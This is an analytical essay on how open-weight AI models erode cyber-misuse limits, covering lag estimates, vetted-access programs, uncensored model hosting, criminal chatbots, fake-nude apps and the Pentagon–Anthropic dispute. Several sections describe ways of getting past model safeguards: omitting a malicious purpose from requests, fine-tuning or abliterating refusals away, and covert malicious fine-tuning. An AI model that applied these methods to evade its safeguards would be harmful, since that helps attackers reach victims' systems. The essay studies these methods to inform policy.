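CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 suggest why its successor refused so little. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, even when the testers used well-known tricks to get an answer. But it never refused any of ten exploit-building tasks that didn't mention a malicious purpose. An attacker can easily leave out the purpose, and a model that refused every exploit request would annoy the security professionals Z.ai wants as customers.

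### How long the closed companies' limits last

If open models eventually match every closed one, limits adopted only by companies with closed models will delay the danger but not prevent it. The length of the delay depends on how far behind the open models are.

AISI measured the lag in two ways. It gave each model 70 short security tasks, ranging from what a technically minded novice could do to what takes a decade of experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI also put the models into a simulated company network, where a full 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

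Epoch AI estimates a longer lag for GLM-5.3 than CAISI does. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, combined several security benchmarks into one index and found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. Epoch AI puts the average lag in general ability since January 2026 at four months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind in general ability.

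| Tester | Open model | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Leading models of January to September 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
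| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |

The disagreement between CAISI and Epoch AI matters because closed models improved so much in April. Mythos Preview already existed four months before GLM-5.3 came out, but six or seven months before, the best closed model was probably Opus 4.6, which was far worse at building exploits. The exploit tests by Anthropic and Z.ai fit the four-month estimate better. But an index that also includes other security skills could reasonably give a longer one, because GLM-5.3 is better at some skills than others.

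All such estimates have weaknesses. *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to pass a given score has often been a little lucky. Benchmarks usually include more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances to be lucky, which makes the lag look longer. We also can't measure today's lag until an open model catches up with today's closed models. Finally, the lags are measured from the closed models' release dates. The companies have stronger unreleased models, so open models are further behind the best systems than the table suggests.

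Suppose, with invented numbers, that defenders with early access to a strong model repair half of the remaining serious flaws every two months. If an equally good open model appears after four months, a quarter of the flaws will still be open to attackers. If it appears after seven months, about 9% will be. A few months can make a large difference if defenders use the time. Anthropic says its partners found more than 10,000 flaws with Mythos Preview before GLM-5.3 came out, but those flaws still have to be repaired, and many organisations are slow to install updates.

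A column in Lawfare argues that governments should give up on keeping strong models from criminals, calling it "an unwinnable battle", and improve their defences instead. The column is probably right that a limit kept by a few companies with closed models can't last for years. But better defences take time to build, and the limit provides some of that time.

So far, competition from open-weight models hasn't made Anthropic drop its limit on hacking. When it released Fable 5.2 in November, more than two months after the weights of GLM-5.3 became public, it still reserved the less restricted version for vetted organisations. It may have kept the limit because its newer model was considerably more dangerous than GLM-5.3. The limit now costs Anthropic more business, though, since a security tester it turns away can download a free model that will help.

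### Where is the damage?

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, took up this question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), two months after the release. He was writing after a run of critical security flaws that people had started to call "Black October", which he describes as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. But he is cautious about treating a large cryptocurrency theft that month as evidence of new harm, because that industry has always suffered thefts. He also sees the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system is working, since more people are now repairing flaws.

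A rise in reported flaws is ambiguous. Defenders report flaws so that someone will fix them, while criminals keep theirs secret, so the number of reports would go up even if AI helped only defenders.

If GLM-5.3 had made serious attacks easy for everybody, we would expect investigators to have publicly traced some to it fairly soon. Supporters of open weights can reasonably ask for an example, and a lack of them would count against the most alarming predictions.

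An absence of reported attacks would be much weaker evidence that the model is doing no harm. Suppose criminals had used GLM-5.3 in 20 serious attacks, and investigators had a 5% chance of identifying the model each time. They would still have a 36% chance of never identifying it. A criminal who runs the model privately leaves no account or chat record for the police to find, and victims may not discover a break-in for months. Some criminals also need time to learn how to use a new tool. A lack of reports in the first two months would therefore be a poor guide to how much harm the model does in its first two years.

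### Removing refusals is cheap

Training a model to refuse leaves its dangerous abilities in place, so someone with the weights can fine-tune it to stop refusing without teaching it anything about hacking or biology.

Removing a model's refusals takes little money or computing time. In *BadLlama*, Pranav Gade and colleagues (2023) removed them from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities. In *Badllama 3*, Dmitrii Volkov (2024) removed them from the much larger 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in 30 minutes on a single chip. Altering a model as large as GLM-5.3 takes more computing power, but still a tiny fraction of what Z.ai used to train it.

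CAISI treats its tests of GLM-5.2's refusals as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model, because the tests only measure what a person can get by typing requests. People can also remove the refusals by altering the model.

Better refusals are still commercially useful to a developer, because most customers use a hosted or unaltered copy, and refusals prevent embarrassing answers and stop careless users. A company that cares mainly about its brand could reasonably rely on refusals alone, even though they do little to stop a determined attacker.

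### Adding an ability is harder

Teaching a model a new skill takes far more work than removing its refusals, but some attackers could do it. A developer deciding whether its weights are safe to publish therefore has to consider what a skilled attacker could train the model to do.

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Before the release, it tested how dangerous an attacker could make the model by fine-tuning it. OpenAI's paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how the company trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, with web browsing for the biology tasks, and compared them with other models.

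Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below "High" risk in both subjects under its safety policy. Gpt-oss may have added slightly to what people could already do in biology with other open models, but it did not advance the frontier much. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

This is a much better test than checking whether the released version refuses, and it is fairly strict because OpenAI has more experience training models than almost any attacker. But its conclusion can go out of date, because the weights stay public while training methods and tools improve. An attacker in 2028 may get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI could in 2025.

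If every developer checks only whether its model is much more dangerous than the models people can already download, small increases can also add up. Twelve releases, each 5% more capable than the last, would together raise capability by 80%, although no single company would have made much difference.

Z.ai developed GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further, which more than doubled its exploit scores in about two months. Most criminals lack the staff, computing power and training exercises that Z.ai had, but a government or a large company could do something similar with a published model.

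Hacking skills are probably easier to add this way than biology skills. A developer can check automatically whether an attack on a test program worked, so a model can practise thousands of times without supervision. Somebody has to run a laboratory experiment to find out whether advice on growing a pathogen is right.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

If refusals are easy to remove and abilities are hard to add, the best way to protect an open model may be to never teach it the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data from which text related to biological threats had been removed. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

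The researchers then acted as attackers and fine-tuned the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens (roughly 2,500 books) of text about biological threats. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this training as models that relied on existing defences added after the main training. They did not get noticeably worse at unrelated subjects.

Filtering training data is cheap enough that even a company with no interest in safety might do it to avoid a scandal. It also keeps working after the company has lost control of the weights. To undo it, an attacker would have to collect a large amount of specialised text, which is much harder than paying for a few hours of computing.

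But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if it was included in a request, for example by a search tool. Agents in 2026 routinely search the web, so filtering works best for information that is hard to find online. The models in the experiment were also much smaller than current ones, and larger models may be better at working out what the filter removed.

Not every developer seems to have taken the opportunity. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions about biology more often and in more detail than the American models it tested. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so it isn't clear how much biological knowledge the model contains.

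Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that filtering works less well against hacking. A buyer with suitable exercises could also train some of the lost skill back into the model.

### Fine-tuning a closed model

Some companies that keep their weights private let customers fine-tune a model through a paid service. The customer uploads examples, and the company trains a private version on its own machines. Businesses like this because they can adapt a strong model to their own documents and style, but customers can also use it to weaken the model's refusals.

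Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023) did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than 20 cents in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They also found that customers could accidentally weaken a model's safeguards somewhat by training it on harmless data. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, Danny Halawi and colleagues (2024) got a version of GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions 99% of the time, and OpenAI's checks on the training data would not have caught the attack.

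Both studies used models that are now old, and companies may have improved their checks since. Unlike a developer of open weights, a company that sells fine-tuning can test each customised model before the customer uses it, run a separate filter on every request, limit the service to customers it has vetted, and shut down a version that turns out to be dangerous. Each of these measures costs money or turns away some honest customers, so a company will be tempted to do less when rivals offer fine-tuning with fewer checks.

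## Who sells what the large companies will not?

When a mainstream AI product refuses a customer, the customer can often get the same help another way. Sometimes the same company sells a less restricted version to customers it has checked. Other people download an open model that somebody has modified to stop it refusing, or pay for an app that makes fake nude pictures. Armed forces are important enough customers to demand their own terms.

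### Vetted access for security work

Any paying customer can use Anthropic's ordinary models to review code and repair known flaws. For security work that the ordinary safeguards block, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels of access since October 2026:

| Level | What it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Studying malware, responding to break-ins, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
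| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks on networks, building exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Test attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None, because Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Anthropic forbids extortion and the mass destruction of data at every level, and approval doesn't loosen the safeguards on biology. Most customers must let Anthropic keep records of what they do and can't simply resell their access. A security firm needs separate permission to use the program for clients, and Anthropic does not yet approve products that let those clients type requests to the model themselves.

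OpenAI gave more people access sooner than Anthropic did. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* reports that in April 2026 OpenAI was expanding its cybersecurity program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Anthropic was then offering Mythos Preview to only a few dozen organisations (Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026)). In August OpenAI divided its program, now called Daybreak, into a Blue level and a less restricted Red level.

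In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of Red customers. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited access because the model could make cyberattacks much worse in the wrong hands. OpenAI's tests support this concern. *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the model reproduced 1,724 Linux flaws and built working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

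OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber's hacking ability "Critical". In August, the company paused work and delayed a release because Astra might have reached that level. Three months later it was selling GPT-6 Cyber for security work, so vetted access seems to have let it sell a capability that had been a reason to withhold a model.

### A limit or a higher price?

OpenAI charges more for the restricted models. Its general model, GPT-6 Astra, costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* lists the security version at $20 and $100. Park, in *OpenAI’s Daybreak Cyber Makes Offensive AI a Premium Product Category*, noticed a similar gap for an earlier model and concluded that OpenAI was charging extra for offensive ability. At the Blue level, however, GPT-5.6 Sol costs the ordinary rate.

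Anthropic doesn't seem to charge extra for Mythos. In July it described its program as free, and subscribers now use Mythos under the same usage rules as Fable. It has also set aside $35 million in credits for open-source developers who fix flaws, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

OpenAI's premium alone wouldn't keep many criminals out. Suppose an attack takes 10 million tokens of output. At these prices, the output would cost $1,000 with GPT-6 Cyber and $500 with Astra, and a criminal who expects a $100,000 ransom would pay the difference. OpenAI's check keeps the criminal out because money alone isn't enough to pass it. Vetted access is therefore a real limit for anyone who fails the check, but a security firm that passes mostly just pays a higher price.

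A company that earns twice as much per token from approved customers has a reason to approve more of them. Anthropic has a milder version of this incentive, since approved customers use more of its models. Companies also risk losing customers who are refused or have to wait. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been running into refusals from all the leading models. Anthropic's reviews for Red Team Access are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand, and testers who are waiting might try GLM-5.3 instead.

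### How checking can fail

Anthropic asks a small testing firm without professional accreditation for a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report or client reference. A fraudster would struggle to assemble these quickly. But evidence of a firm's identity and past work is only a rough guide to what its employees will do in future.

It is also difficult to check whose network the customer is attacking, because a request to break into a client's server can look exactly like a request to break into a stranger's. Anthropic requires some applicants to confirm that somebody with authority over a system approves each test in advance, but the company has to rely heavily on the customer's word.

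Organisations also attest that they have account protections such as strong login checks, and SecurityBrief UK describes a similar arrangement at OpenAI. If the attestation is wrong, a criminal may be able to steal an approved account and skip the vetting. In a lawsuit that became public in January 2025, Microsoft said a group had used stolen customer credentials to get into its AI service and had sold other people access, along with software for evading the safeguards.

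Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, which is fair to honest testers with incomplete paperwork but helps persistent criminals. If 100 criminals apply and the check catches 95% of them, five get in on the first attempt. If the rest try up to twice more with the same chance of success, about 14 get in altogether.

Records of use give the company a second chance to catch customers who lied about who they are. If a supposed security-testing firm is attacking hospitals in six countries, the company can notice and close the account.

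### Models with the refusals taken out

In July 2026, Hugging Face, the largest public library of open models, hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Abliteration removes the small part of a model's internal workings that largely determines whether it refuses a request. Andrew Arditi and colleagues described that mechanism in 2024.

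The count is a poor measure of danger. Anyone can attach a label, several entries may be versions of one model, and a small, old model can't build a serious exploit even if it never refuses. The few altered copies of the strongest models matter far more, and Stokel-Walker found some, including versions of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1.

Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model altered to remove its refusals can do these things, but its maker can say it wasn't designed for them. In early October Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Another altered GLM-5.3 from the same account stayed up, although it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in its creator's own tests. Other models openly marketed for attacks also stayed up, and the company did not answer Stokel-Walker's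 questions about the difference in treatment.

If Hugging Face enforces the policy mainly against model names, uploaders can comply by choosing a blander name. Testing what each model can do would be much more useful but also much more expensive, and Hugging Face earns very little from people who upload free files.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face could change this in either direction. Nvidia has a far more valuable brand to protect than Hugging Face, and far more money for a plaintiff to pursue. But it also sells the chips people use to run open models, so it has a commercial reason to keep the library large and easy to use.

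The developer of one tool for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that it turns a model into "an answering machine" and nothing more. He also says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face Revealed to Be Hosting Cyberattack Models* (Ho, 2026), a Taiwanese article. He may be right about most downloads, since ordinary models refuse many innocent questions. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, agrees that defenders can use unrestricted models to investigate flaws, but he also calls the collection "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Even if most users are honest, a few skilled criminals can do a great deal of damage, and Hugging Face does not know which users they are.

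Woodward also points out that a determined criminal could remove a model's refusals without help, but hosting an altered model makes it available to everyone. Taking down altered models would therefore mostly affect people with less skill or patience, which critics of hosting rules often overlook.

### Paid chatbots for criminals

Since 2023, sellers on criminal forums have also offered subscriptions to chatbots that supposedly refuse nothing. An early one cost about $200 a month. By late 2025, researchers at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had found one for $50 a month, or $220 for permanent access. Nobody has a reliable figure for the size of the whole trade, and some sellers are swindling their customers.

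The price is falling, as one would expect when good altered models are free. The sellers offer mainly convenience, since few of them could train a strong model. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two of these services and found that one ran on xAI's Grok and the other on a model from the French company Mistral. A service that secretly sends its customers' requests to a large company depends on that company not noticing, so it is much more exposed to interference than one that runs an open model on rented computers.

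Publicity can hurt even these sellers, because the police may notice them. The man behind the best-known early service had no respectable brand to lose, but he closed it in August 2023, complaining that it had attracted too much attention.

### Apps that make fake nude pictures

Fake-nude apps turn an ordinary photograph of someone, usually a woman or girl, into a realistic nude. They are the clearest example of a niche product that harms people other than its customers. The large AI companies mostly block such requests, though Grok users could make similar pictures of real people during the scandal of early 2026.

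Graphika, a company that studies online networks, counted 24 million visitors to 34 of these services in September 2023. In July 2025 the publication Indicator found 85 websites that together averaged 18.5 million visitors a month. The two counts cover different sites, so the apparent fall may not be real. Indicator estimated that 18 of the sites could be earning a combined total of up to $36 million a year from credits and subscriptions.

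Websites that sell fake nudes are small businesses by the standards of the AI industry. OpenAI or Google would gain almost nothing from entering this market and would risk a scandal, so brand risk strongly deters them. It has little effect on an anonymous website whose customers come for the fake nudes.

The anonymous sites still relied on reputable companies. Of the 85 that Indicator examined, 62 used Amazon or Cloudflare to host or deliver their pages, and 54 let customers log in with a Google account. These suppliers could cut the sites off, but they serve millions of websites and don't inspect most of them, so someone had to alert them first.

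App stores also missed many apps that could undress people in pictures. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, found 55 in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. Together they had about 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue. Many had other uses, such as swapping faces in videos, so only part of that money came from fake nudes. Apple removed 28 of the apps after the group complained. Both stores take a cut of many sales, which gives them a small incentive to act slowly, although the bad publicity probably costs them more than they earn from these apps.

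Courts and regulators have closed some services and driven others out of particular places. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that had received more than 200 million visits in six months. By June 2025, ten of the sites were offline or had blocked Californians, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000. Meta sued a Hong Kong company that month for advertising fake-nude apps on Facebook and Instagram. Another company withdrew three services from Australia after the country's online safety regulator warned it, but people in other countries could still use them.

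The American Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, real or fake, without their consent. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. It applies mainly to users and the sites where they share pictures, so a company can still sell a tool for making fake images to someone who keeps the results private.

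Payment companies can put pressure on sellers that ignore foreign courts, because a business with thousands of small customers needs a convenient way to charge them. But sellers can disguise what they are charging for. The Guardian reported in 2024 that payments to one fake-nude app went through a London company that claimed to be in a different business. Sellers can also accept cryptocurrency instead, though they probably lose many customers that way, particularly teenagers who have never used it.

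### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The American military had an unusually strong bargaining position with AI companies. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). For a time, it was the only AI company cleared for confidential military work (DW). Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

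In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which follows the court's account, reports that Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept. Amodei refused on the 26th. In early March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and his department ordered its removal within 180 days.

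Rivals quickly took the business. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline. It accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes", but said it had kept bans on mass domestic surveillance and on directing autonomous weapons, and would run its own safeguards on the models. It added clearer wording about spying on Americans a few days later, after critics called the first version too weak. The deal suggests that the Pentagon may have objected less to the limits than to a supplier deciding when they applied.

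Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude by September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that military users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster. Michael had a strong incentive to present the change as a success. But he also said that relying on one supplier had been a mistake, and a customer with several suppliers is much less vulnerable when one refuses.

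Anthropic's refusal therefore gave the military some months of extra work but didn't deprive it of a strong model. TechSpot reports that the military used Claude in its raid on Venezuela and the war with Iran before the change was complete. The public record doesn't show whether any replacement has done the two things Anthropic ruled out, so the refusal may have mattered more than the quick replacement suggests.

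The courts have split over the punishment. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic and struck down one of the two designations (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) explains that the Pentagon can still reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier. The ruling only stops the government from using its other powers to punish the company.

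On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing. In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to one.

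The appeals court's majority accepted that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorised work. The military therefore saw a security risk in the same power that lets a developer strengthen a hosted model's safeguards. Other governments may reach the same conclusion about American suppliers, and open weights would give them a model that no company can alter or switch off.

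### Where niche sellers can still be stopped

A niche seller usually needs somewhere to put its product, a way to collect payment, computers to run the model, and a place where customers will find it. How much each matters depends on the customers.

Payment companies and app stores have the most power over sellers who want many ordinary customers. In May 2025 Civitai, a website for sharing image models, banned models of real people under pressure from its payment processors. It lost its card processing anyway because it still allowed other explicit content. But the news site 404 Media found in July that users had copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, where they were free, which gave payment companies less power to get them removed.

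Hosting is the obvious place to intervene against altered models. A takedown makes a model harder to find, particularly for beginners, although anyone with a copy can upload it again. A large host could do more by refusing to carry any altered version of the few open models with serious hacking ability. That would inconvenience some honest researchers, but they could still make their own copies or ask for vetted access.

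Computing power is a barrier to misuse only for the largest models. Many image models run on a good home computer, so cloud companies cannot stop people from using them to make fake nudes. GLM-5.3 is too large for almost any home computer, so most criminals who wanted to run it would have to rent machines. Cloud companies could demand proof of identity from those customers. But they have little commercial reason to inspect what customers run, because honest businesses choose open models partly for privacy and would move to a competitor that did not inspect their work.

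None of this would hold back an army, which can buy its own computers and pay suppliers directly. In that market, customers press sellers to drop any limits they try to keep.
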